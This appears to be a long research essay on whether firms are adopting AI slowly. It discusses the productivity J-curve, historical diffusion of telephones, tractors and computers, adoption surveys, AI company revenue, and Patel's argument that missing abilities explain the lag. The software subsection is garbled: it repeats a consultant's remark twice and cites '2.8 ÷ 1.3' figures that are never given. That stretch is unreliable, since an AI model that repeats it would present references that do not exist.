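The firm's measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year and jumps by 28% in the third. Both figures are misleading because they leave out the work of ten people who spend years 1 and 2 building a better way of working. If that work is worth the $1m a year of output that the firm gives up for it, the firm's true output in those two years is still $10m a year.

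In year 3 the statistics overstate productivity growth instead. They count the whole 15% gain as productivity, although part of it comes from the $2m of intangible capital the firm now owns. If that capital has to earn 20% a year to cover interest and wear, it accounts for $0.4m of the extra $1.5m, and productivity has risen by only 11%.

Measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly forming a J on a graph. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that this effect was large for software and smaller for computer hardware. After they counted intangible investment, American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The effect for AI was still small in 2018 but growing.

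Flat productivity figures are therefore weak evidence that AI is doing nothing. They are also weak evidence that a boom is coming, because a firm that wasted two years on a useless tool would have the same figures for those years. Mismeasurement can hide gains in the early years, but it can also make productivity look better than it is. Nomura and Tatsumi point out that firms also buy a lot of outside help with AI, and if statisticians underestimate that help, they will overstate productivity.

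The curve combines a real delay with an accounting one. Correct accounting would remove the dip, but the better way of working would still take two years to build, and customers in the example would still have $1m less to buy in each of those years.

### Goldman Sachs's dates for AI

In July 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs, measured how long the wait was for computers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports that she compared industries over time and found a modest drag on productivity for four years, followed by four years with no clear effect. He then matches the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 with that of the personal computer in 1981, which gives 2030 for the first clear gains and 2034 for the peak. The other AI dates below follow from the same addition:

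| Years after launch | What happened with computers | Computers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The initial drag ended | 1985 | 2026 |
| 8 | Gains became statistically significant | 1989 | 2030 |
| 12 | The effect peaked at about 0.6 percentage points | 1993 | 2034 |
| 15 | The boom appeared in national figures | 1996 | 2037 |

The AI dates start from the first ChatGPT, treating it as the equivalent of the PC. If it was too unreliable for most firms, and the right equivalent came out in 2025, every AI date moves three years later.

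Peng gives three reasons for the computer-era lag, and the first two apply less to AI. Chips and telecom equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s, whereas a firm can now rent AI by the month. Many uses of computers, above all the internet, were worth little until many other people were connected, but a chatbot is useful to its first customer. The third reason, the effort of reorganising, applies much more directly to AI. Peng estimates that every dollar spent on computer and communications hardware required at least $1.70 of intangible investment in software, data and new ways of working. Spending on reorganisation rose sharply only in the mid-1990s, and the biggest gains went to the industries that spent most on it, rather than to those that bought the most hardware or bought it first.

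Investment in AI hardware is growing faster than computer investment did at the same stage, while spending on reorganisation seems to be growing more slowly than in the 1990s. Official statistics may be missing some of this spending, since a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies about $280 billion of intangible spending on AI in 2026. Workers may also be holding reorganisation back. In an April survey by the software firm WalkMe, more than 54% said they had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past month and done the work by hand. Some presumably feared for their jobs, but others may have found that the tools didn't work well enough.

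The curve is also based on the assumption that AI's effect will be about as large as the computer's. A gain of 0.6 percentage points is far smaller than the 20 to 30% annual growth that Cotra used to define transformative AI. Peng's estimate is a reasonable guide to when AI tools like those of the past few years will affect the statistics. It is of little use for an AI that could do much of the reorganising itself, because no computer in 1985 could interview staff, rewrite procedures and connect databases.

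### AT&T and the telephone switchboard

The history of the American telephone company AT&T helps show what goes on inside a firm while it reorganises, which national figures can't. AT&T took almost a century to replace its switchboard operators, even though it had most of the advantages that slow firms are supposed to lack. It was rich and well managed, made its own equipment, and had studied the new technology for years.

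In AT&T's early exchanges, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a board. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919. Dial service had reached 32% of its telephone network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in 1978.

For much of the first 30 years, adoption was slow because the technology wasn't good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service than human operators. The machines needed about another decade of work to match the operators' speed and accuracy.

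Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the operators' role in the business was just as much of an obstacle. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them for billing, looked up numbers and helped callers who were lost. To replace them, AT&T had to find another way to do all of this. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, sometimes put up new buildings, and teach the public to dial. Callers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, so a dial with only numbers was no use to them until an engineer thought of printing letters beside the numbers. Many of AT&T's regional managers also doubted that the machines would be reliable or save money, which was probably the closest thing to inertia among these obstacles.

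#### Why automating half can be worse than automating nothing

A small model by Feigenbaum and Gross shows why such a firm may do nothing for years and then change everything. The firm has several activities, such as billing, and each relies on one shared task, here the connecting of calls. The cost of an activity for each unit of output is:

g = 1 − (α/2)(s + a) − βm

s is 1 if a machine does the shared task and 0 if people do it, and a is the same for the activity itself. α is the saving from automating both. m is 1 when people do both or machines do both, and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much the firm gains when the two fit together.

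If α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the activity costs 0.85 when people do everything and 0.65 when machines do everything. If the firm automates only the shared task, the cost rises to 0.90, because the firm saves 0.10 on labour but loses 0.15 on the poor fit. Automating only the shared task raises costs whenever β is greater than α/2. Automating everything avoids this loss, but the firm must then pay a fixed cost for the shared task and for every activity, so this is worthwhile only if the machines save enough to cover those costs.

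A manager could run a fair trial of a new machine without changing the work around it, find that it made things worse, and send it back. Some disappointing AI trials may have failed for this reason, and might have succeeded if the firm had also changed its billing, records and approvals. But a poor tool would also produce a poor result, so the result alone doesn't show which was the cause.

#### Why it took another 59 years

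After 1919 AT&T knew how to automate switching, and the size of each local market largely determined the pace. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises with this number, so a market with ten times as many subscribers would save about 100 times as much by automating. By 1940 at least part of the telephone service was automatic in 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample, but in only 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of the smaller ones.

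For a town of 2,000 people, keeping the operators was often cheaper, so cost mostly explains why the last exchanges took so long to automate. But a few independent companies put Strowger's switch into rural exchanges before AT&T used it at all. They had trouble staffing a switchboard around the clock, and they had no national network built around operators.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, and a competitor might have forced it to move faster. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation rewarded investment in equipment, and that Britain and Australia took just as long, finishing in 1976 and 1991. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so these cases don't show whether competition would have sped up the change.

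### How long countries have taken

AT&T could be an unusually slow case, but large international datasets also show long lags. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, and that newer technologies spread faster. An update published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, covers 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. It finds an average lag of 41 years and confirms that lags have shortened.

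The 45-year average is a poor forecast for an American law firm because it includes poor countries that waited generations for railways or electricity. It also counts from invention, when many technologies, such as Newcomen's steam engine and Strowger's switch, barely worked. The argument from inertia depends on the lag between a useful product and its widespread use, which is shorter.

The averages can also make diffusion look more complete than it is, because a country can adopt a technology and then use very little of it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, report that the gap between countries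 has closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. They also found that diffusion doesn't follow a logistic curve when it is measured by how intensively people use a technology.

AI is newer than any technology in the 2010 study, so the trend suggests that its adoption lag will be well below the average. How far below depends on why the earlier lags were so long.

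### Hybrid corn and tractors

A long lag doesn't by itself show that anyone was slow to act. Two studies of American farming illustrate this well, because farmers have a reputation for resisting change.

Hybrid corn, which seed companies began to sell in the 1920s, yielded about 15% more on the same land with the same equipment. By 1945 farmers were planting it on 90% of the Corn Belt, according to Kent Beck, a software engineer who compares its spread with that of AI. Sociologists who interviewed 259 Iowa farmers in the early 1940s emphasised the influence of neighbours and salesmen on the decision to switch. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches showed that profit also mattered, as farmers switched sooner and faster in regions where hybrid seed was more profitable.

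Part of the delay in adopting hybrid corn came from a lack of suitable seed. A hybrid that does well in Iowa may do badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop separate seed for each area, and they began where they expected the largest sales. Many southern farmers who planted ordinary corn in 1940 had no suitable hybrid to buy. Once good seed was available, hybrid corn spread quickly. This fits the idea that the need for complementary investment slows adoption, since a farmer could plant hybrid corn without reorganising the farm.

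Tractors took much longer to spread, from about 1910 to 1960. In a 2014 paper, Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri reproduced this slow spread well with a model in which farmers always choose the cheapest method and face no obstacles to changing. Their result challenged economists who had often cited tractors as a case of farmers resisting progress. Early tractors were poor and improved over decades. More importantly, farming with horses takes a lot of labour, and labour stayed cheap until wages rose around the Second World War, so farmers who kept horses in 1930 were often right to do so.

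Manuelli and Seshadri have shown that the slow spread of tractors isn't evidence that habit delayed adoption, because a model without obstacles to adoption also fits the facts. Habit may still have played a part, since other models could fit them too.

#### What this implies for AI

If cost and quality set the pace, a technology that improves quickly should also spread quickly. Suppose a tool starts to pay for the firm it suits best at some level of value for money, and for the firm it suits least only at 100 times that level. If value for money grows by a factor r each year, the time between the first firm and the last is:

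ln 100 / ln r

If value for money improves by 5% a year (r = 1.05), this is 94 years, and if it doubles each year, this is less than seven. AI is much nearer to the fast case. McKinsey cites estimates that the length of task AI can reliably handle has doubled about every four months since 2023, while the computing cost of each query has been falling. Someone who accepts the economists' explanation of tractors should therefore expect a much shorter lag for AI.

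This conclusion leaves out the cost of reorganising, which doesn't fall with the price of AI. If a firm spends $1.70 on new ways of working for every $1 of technology, as Peng estimated for computers, its total cost is $2.70. Free technology would reduce that to $1.70, a saving of only 37%. Cheaper AI can therefore cut most of the total cost only if it also makes reorganising cheaper, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records. Nomura and Tatsumi expect reorganising to become cheaper as firms reuse what they learned from earlier projects.

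Fast improvement can also be a reason to wait. Suppose a firm could reorganise around AI this year for $2m, or next year for $1m because next year's tools will need less adapting. Waiting saves $1m but means losing a year of benefits, so the firm should wait if those benefits are worth less than $1m. A firm that expects its new procedures to be out of date in 18 months has a similar reason to wait. As AI improves, the benefits lost by waiting grow and the savings shrink, so firms that had seemed inactive may then all reorganise within a year or two.

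Falling wages could slow adoption, as falling horse prices did. If AI reduces demand for bookkeepers and their pay falls, keeping them becomes cheaper, and some employers will put off replacing them.

### Management and AI

British evidence suggests that differences in management, as well as price and quality, affect when firms adopt AI. Similar firms can buy the same models at similar prices, so if only price and quality mattered, they would adopt AI at about the same time. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, used an Office for National Statistics survey with 23 questions about management, such as how a firm sets targets, solves problems and deals with poor performance. They combined the answers into a score for 2020 and checked which firms were using AI in 2023.

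Better-managed firms were more likely to use AI. A management score 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a 2.5 to 2.8 percentage point higher chance of using AI, after controlling for productivity, size, industry, age, region and ownership. The link was stronger for AI than for cloud computing, robots or specialised software and equipment. Firms that were good at setting targets and firms that let lower levels of the organisation make decisions about products were especially likely to use AI.

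Economists call a firm's routines and skills organisational capital. A firm can't buy them along with a software licence, and they take years to build. If using AI well depends on them more than using earlier technologies did, badly managed firms could lag for a long time however cheap the models become, unless better-run competitors take their customers first.

The study can't prove that good management causes adoption, because an ambitious owner might cause both. It may also understate the link. Half of the firms in the survey said AI didn't apply to their business, and Coyle and her colleagues left these out of the main comparison. Some of those firms may have been right, but a badly managed firm is probably more likely to dismiss a tool it could use.

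The answers date from 2023, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own. Agents might need less from a firm's managers, since they can work out many steps themselves, or more, because somebody has to decide what an agent may do without asking and check that it has done the work.

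## How fast and how deeply AI is being adopted

Suppose one person at a 50-person accountancy firm pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses it to tidy up emails. The firm will count as an AI adopter in surveys of business AI use and in card payment data. But its staff spend almost none of their working hours using AI, its procedures haven't changed since last year, and its clients get the same accounts at the same price.

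"Adoption" can therefore mean at least five things:

- someone at the firm uses AI for some part of its work;
- the firm pays for an AI product;
- staff spend a substantial share of their hours with AI;
- the firm has redesigned its work around AI;
- the firm produces more, or produces the same with fewer people.

The second premise of the argument from inertia, that AI is no exception to slow change, may be true of some of these stages of adoption and false of others. Most firms reach the stages in roughly this order, so the last would come after the first even if no firm were slow.

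### Estimates from 20% to 90%

Most surveys ask only whether a firm uses AI at all, and the latest results range from a fifth of firms to nearly all. The lowest figure comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares that figure with McKinsey's survey and with payment data from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. A fourth figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of senior executives run with central banks.

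| Source | Share using AI | Date | Coverage | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 19.8% | Two weeks to early May 2026 | Representative sample of American businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Ramp | 55.9% | September 2026 | More than 85,000 American businesses | A payment for an AI product that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Any current use |
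| McKinsey | Nearly 90% | May and June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function |

The estimates differ largely because they cover different firms. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, whereas most American businesses have fewer than ten employees. Ramp's customers have already chosen a fairly new kind of financial software, so they are probably keener on new tools than most firms. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, takes Ramp's figure to mean that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but the figure covers only Ramp's sample.

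Payment data can understate use because they miss free chatbots and AI features inside other software. They are more useful for comparing industries. In Ramp's data, software and publishing firms have had the highest adoption rates since 2023, with finance close behind, while restaurants and hotels have the lowest. Adoption varies much more by industry than by firm size.

The Census figure gives a café with four staff the same weight as a national retailer. If one firm has 100 staff, nine others have five each, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI, but that firm employs 69% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights firms by employment. It reports that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

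Workers report more AI use than their employers do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites another national survey, in which about 41% of people said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Even if everyone at the AI-using firms used it, they would account for only 32 of those 41 percentage points, so the other 9 must come from people at firms that reported no AI use. The two surveys word their questions differently, so the exact gap isn't reliable, but many people have evidently started using AI before their employer did, or at least before their employer knew.

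#### How fast the share of firms is growing

The Census survey also gives a rough measure of how fast adoption is growing. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. The Census Bureau then broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so later figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. Under the new question, the share rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to 19.8% in early May 2026.

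The logistic curve from the first section turns these figures into a time. Its speed k is the yearly change in ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the share of firms that have adopted:

- If about a tenth of firms used AI in September 2025 under the old question, 68% growth gives k ≈ 0.56. At that speed the share takes about eight years to go from 10% to 90%.
- The rise from 18% to 19.8% in four months gives k ≈ 0.35, or almost 13 years.

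The second estimate relies on a small change that rounding alone could distort, and both assume that every firm will eventually use AI. Still, they suggest that AI is spreading about as fast as the slower technology in the earlier example, which took ten years. Electric motors spread more slowly than either, and the growth in their share of factory power between 1909 and 1929 gives k ≈ 0.12 and a time of about 37 years. That comparison favours AI, because a share of factory power measures how much work the motors did, while the Census counts a firm as using AI even if it does so only once a fortnight.

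If firms were putting off changes they had already decided to make, we would expect more firms to plan to use AI than later use it. A working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, as described by TechInformed, compares the two. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. The gap had closed by late 2025, when just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months. Just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The totals could match even if some firms failed to carry out their plans and others adopted AI unexpectedly. But they give no sign of a growing backlog of firms that intend to adopt AI without doing so. Most firms without AI don't plan to use it soon.

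### Faster than the computer at home, about as fast at work

"The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI", a 2024 paper by economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, is the best-known comparison of generative AI's adoption with that of earlier technologies. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and measured time from each technology's first mass-market product. Almost 40% of respondents used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Only about 20% of people used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and about 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its PC.

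The difference was much smaller at work, where about 28% of workers used generative AI in 2024, compared with about 25% who used a computer in 1984. Bick and his co-authors concluded that AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the PC, and faster than both the PC and the internet when they included use at home.

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) write in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the share of American employees using AI at work doubled from 20% to 40% between 2023 and 2025. They attribute this fast adoption to AI's usefulness, to the devices and internet connections people already had, and to how little training typing a question requires. By comparison, the PC took about 20 years from its launch to reach most American homes.

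In these comparisons, it takes much less commitment to count as an AI user than as a computer user. The first IBM PC cost over $1,500, so a household that bought one probably meant to use it, whereas trying a chatbot costs nothing. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts the same as an office worker who spent all day at a computer in 1984. Bick and his co-authors estimated that workers were using generative AI in only 1 to 5% of all working hours in late 2024.

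The comparison with the PC also gives little support to the argument that AI is an exception to slow change, because the PC spread quickly but took much longer to have its full effect on productivity. A quarter of American workers used a computer at work three years after the PC's launch, but the productivity effect didn't peak until about 1993, according to the Goldman Sachs estimates described earlier.

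### How much adopters use it

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of executives said they used AI in a typical week, but usage averaged only 1.5 hours. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior finance managers, whose own use is a poor guide to how much their staff use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, and found that early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, and that marketing staff sent more than executives.

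Using AI for an hour or two a week has too small an effect to show up in a firm's accounts. If an employee spends 1.5 hours a week using AI for work that would otherwise take two hours, they save half an hour, or 1.25% of a 40-hour week. Even if every employee saved that much, a finance chief would have trouble noticing it among the normal changes in sales.

Use is growing quickly from this low base. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT Enterprise produced about seven times as many tokens (the word fragments that make up a language model's text) in March 2026 as in June 2025. Firms that were already customers in June 2025 increased their use almost fourfold, which accounts for about half of the growth. Newer customers account for the rest.

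A count of adopters would miss half of this growth, because it doesn't change when an existing customer quadruples its use. Token counts can also mislead, since a model that writes longer answers produces more tokens without doing more useful work. OpenAI employees and paid contractors did the research. Firms that buy OpenAI's enterprise product are larger and spend more on research than others, so the growth may be untypical of firms in general, but it shows that a firm's use can deepen within months of its first purchase.

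People have also been handing over larger pieces of work to AI. Appel and colleagues classified conversations with Claude by whether the user delegated a complete task or worked through it step by step. The delegated share rose from 27% to 39% in the eight months to August 2025. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77% of use followed patterns of automation. These customers were among the most advanced, though, because connecting a model this way takes technical staff.

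Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, judge that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, call adoption among American firms "widespread but shallow". McKinsey found that only about a quarter of organisations outside its top group have redesigned their workflows, which fits both assessments well, especially as its respondents come from unusually large firms.

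Companies can spend heavily on AI before any such change occurs. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) reports that a guest at a private dinner for human resources executives described taking over a $10 million AI bill that nobody could connect to a clear benefit. That company would count as a successful adopter in Ramp's data.

### From faster work to more output

Experiments usually find that AI makes individual tasks faster. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence up to September 2025 and found productivity gains of 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments in workplaces. Gains were generally lower still in studies of firms that had introduced AI for their own reasons. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, which probably explains part of the drop, because such tasks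 leave out steps like getting colleagues to approve a press release.

The results also vary a lot by worker. Brookings (2026) cites a study in which an AI assistant helped customer support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among novices. It also cites METR's trial with experienced programmers, who took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about programmers today, but surveys that ask about the past three years still cover early 2025.

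#### Software

Software should show the effects of AI first, because programmers adopted it early and already work with digital tools. A workplace consultant told Peck that AI has made writing code faster but hasn't sped up deciding what to do with the code. Somebody still has to decide what to build, then review and test the code.

If both figures held for the same project, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2). Some of the extra code may have gone into better or larger releases, though users would then probably have downloaded more. It is more likely that releases are limited by the other work they require. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it, just as the partner in the earlier example still spent five hours reviewing the contract. A workplace consultant similarly told Peck that AI has sped up writing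 code but not working out what to do with it.

#### Pay and hours in Denmark

Denmark has unusually good data on what happens after workers adopt AI, because researchers can link surveys to government records of everyone's pay and hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this for about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, including accountants, journalists and software developers. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours up to 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

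A worker who saves 3% of a 37-hour week gains about an hour. They might spend it doing more work, checking their work more carefully or taking longer breaks, and their recorded hours would stay the same. The Danish result shows that early chatbots barely affected pay and employment, but it doesn't show whether they improved the work. The data also end before AI agents could take on long tasks.

#### What executives report

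Among the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. They expect more from the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Change |
|---|---|
| Productivity, all four countries | +1.4% |
| Productivity, US executives only | +2.25% |
| Output, all four countries | +0.8% |
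| Employment, all four countries | −0.7% |

The American figure works out to 0.75% a year, slightly more than the peak effect of computers in the Goldman Sachs estimates. So executives expect a boost that is substantial by ordinary standards, and they expect it within three years, much sooner than the boost from computers came. But it is far below the growth that would make AI transformative, and executives have little reason to know what AI will be able to do in 2028.

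Baslandze and colleagues surveyed American executives and got more positive answers about productivity so far. The gains came more from new products and higher demand than from cutting costs. However, measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. Some executives may be overestimating AI, or their companies' financial accounts may not reflect improvements that don't yet bring in sales, such as better service.

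### National productivity

American productivity looks healthy in the latest figures. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It rose 2.1% over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

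The yearly figure of 2.1% is the better guide. Growth at an annual rate of 3.6% adds about 0.9% in a single quarter, so the previous three quarters must have added only about 1.2% together, or 1.6% at an annual rate. Growth of 2.1% is faster than in the sluggish 2010s, but it is close to the American average since 1947 and can be explained without a new technology.

Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far. In the newsletter post *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas takes the opposite view. He had earlier found no sign of AI in the national data, but changed his mind in March 2026 after statisticians revised productivity sharply upwards.

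A single quarter of data, or a single revision, can't settle whether AI is raising productivity. In January 2026, as Brookings notes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of American employment in March 2025 by 898,000 jobs, or nearly 0.6%. If the output estimate stays the same, that revision raises measured output per worker by about 0.6%, which is almost as much as American executives expect from AI in a year. Firms that are reorganising can also look less productive than they are, an effect known as the productivity J-curve.

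Productivity statistics can't distinguish a small effect of AI from none, but they rule out AI having transformed the economy by the autumn of 2026. If AI were already adding five percentage points to annual productivity growth, revisions and unmeasured investment couldn't plausibly hide it.

### Hiring

AI may affect jobs before it affects output. A firm that doubts it will need as many junior analysts next year can stop hiring them immediately, without redesigning any of its work.

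The evidence on whether AI has reduced hiring is conflicting. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite American research finding that companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%. Carollo and colleagues found some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but describe the overall effect on employment as small and mixed. More than nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on their own workforce. Some may have counted only dismissals and overlooked the vacancies they never opened. A few very large employers could also account for much of any fall in hiring while hardly affecting the percentage of executives who report a change.

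If AI did cause the fall in junior hiring at those American companies, it affected young workers sooner than the argument from inertia implies. Staff leave every year, and an employer can choose not to replace them without changing its routines.

### What customers spend

The revenue of AI companies has grown much faster than any count of adopters. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, reports Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In the first half of the year it was $16.3 billion, compared with $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. By quarter, the figures for 2026 are:

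| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | Not given |
| Second | $11.6bn | 144% |
| Third | $17.0bn | 47% |

Growth has slowed, but 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year if it continued. Usage grew faster than revenue because price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter sales. Anthropic also made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on buying expensive computing power at short notice, something a company with slow customer growth wouldn't normally need to do.

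Anthropic's growth overstates that of the industry, because Anthropic took some of its business from rivals. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying OpenAI has levelled off since late 2025, and Anthropic has overtaken it. But OpenAI was growing quickly before that. Its finance chief said in January 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Both companies were growing severalfold a year at the same time, so they can't merely have been taking customers from each other.

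Revenue is better evidence than a survey answer in one respect, because customers are giving up money. But it doesn't measure how much they gain, since some may be experimenting and others may be buying AI because their competitors do. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, about 0.2% of American output even if every customer is American. Spending on that scale can grow twelvefold in a year while leaving national productivity almost unchanged.

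The growth may also come from a narrow part of the economy. Coding was the largest single use of Claude in the 2025 data from Appel and colleagues, so much of the growth may reflect software teams using AI more heavily. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI had so far brought no financial return to American companies outside technology. Peck reports that revenue per worker and profit margins had stayed flat at the S&P 500 companies other than the seven largest technology firms. Margins can stay flat even if AI saves companies money, because they can pass the savings on to customers as lower prices. Flat revenue per worker is stronger evidence that AI had no effect, though falling prices would lower that too.

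Anthropic's prospectus lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to the company's growth. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic's customers say.

### Which measures support slow adoption

Individual use, the amount of text firms generate with AI, and spending on AI are all evidence against slow adoption. People took up chatbots faster than the PC or the internet, often without waiting for their employers, and the firms in OpenAI's records multiplied their use within a year. Arguments that assume people are reluctant to try AI are wrong about most office workers.

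The share of firms that use AI gives the argument moderate support. A rise from 10% to 90% of firms in eight to 13 years would be quick by historical standards, but slow compared with forecasts in which AI changes most work by 2030. This matters less if the last firms to adopt AI are cafés and small builders, as Ramp's ranking of industries suggests, because the economy could change a great deal without them.

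The data on redesigned work and measured output fit a slow transition best, and they matter most for estimating when the economy will have changed. But they would probably look similar at this stage in a fast transition. In 1984, about a quarter of American workers used a computer at work, and computers were still reducing productivity slightly. So we can't tell from the absence of a boom four years after ChatGPT whether the lag will be ten years or thirty.

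Much of the evidence for slow adoption also predates current AI. The Danish records end in 2024, the executives answered their survey by January 2026, and OpenAI's records end in March, when firms still used ChatGPT Enterprise overwhelmingly for conversation rather than agents. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled after that. The next round of surveys will show whether the customers behind that growth have reorganised their work or only bought more of the same help.

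## Whether slow adoption reflects inertia or missing abilities

Most firms that use AI use it lightly. Their staff and managers may be slow to adopt a tool that would help them, or the tool may be unable to do most of what they need.

If AI can already do most office work and firms are just slow to adopt it, human-level AI is very near, but if firms hold back because AI can't do the work, their low use of it is evidence that human-level AI is further off. Someone who explains low use by inertia therefore can't also cite low use as evidence that people overrate the technology.

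### Patel's case for missing abilities

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, blames slow adoption on missing abilities. He calls talk of slow diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse, and thinks people use it to avoid admitting that the models can't yet do most valuable work.

The ability Patel has in mind is learning on the job. At a dinner he describes, a biologist said she spends time looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thinks the reply misses what makes the biologist useful. Another lab prepares its slides differently, and she has many other small tasks that change from day to day. A person can learn these without the employer having to build a training programme for each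 one.

In a June 2025 post, Patel wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for producing his show (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He argued that big companies were holding back because it is hard to get ordinary human-like work out of a language model, not because their managers were "stodgy". Inertia is a poor explanation in his own case, since he runs a small business and badly wants the tools to work.

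### The comparison with skilled immigrants

Patel also quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues that skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants enter the economy immediately and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. This is his reply to people who expect AGI to enter the economy slowly because new technologies usually do. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) defines AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills, and adds that it doesn't exist yet.

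Patel thinks an AI as capable as a human worker would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but a firm that liked one copy of a model could start another. Since firms hire people all the time despite the trouble, they would take on equally capable AI at least as fast. They haven't, so Patel concludes that AI isn't as capable as the people firms hire.

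This only shows that the AI of 2025 fell short of a skilled person. An AI that fell well short could still be able to do a third of all office work, and firms might not yet have given it most of that work. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. He says that Patel, when pressed, fell back on the claim that AGI hasn't arrived, which is different from the claim that diffusion is no obstacle.

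#### How quickly immigrants really fit in

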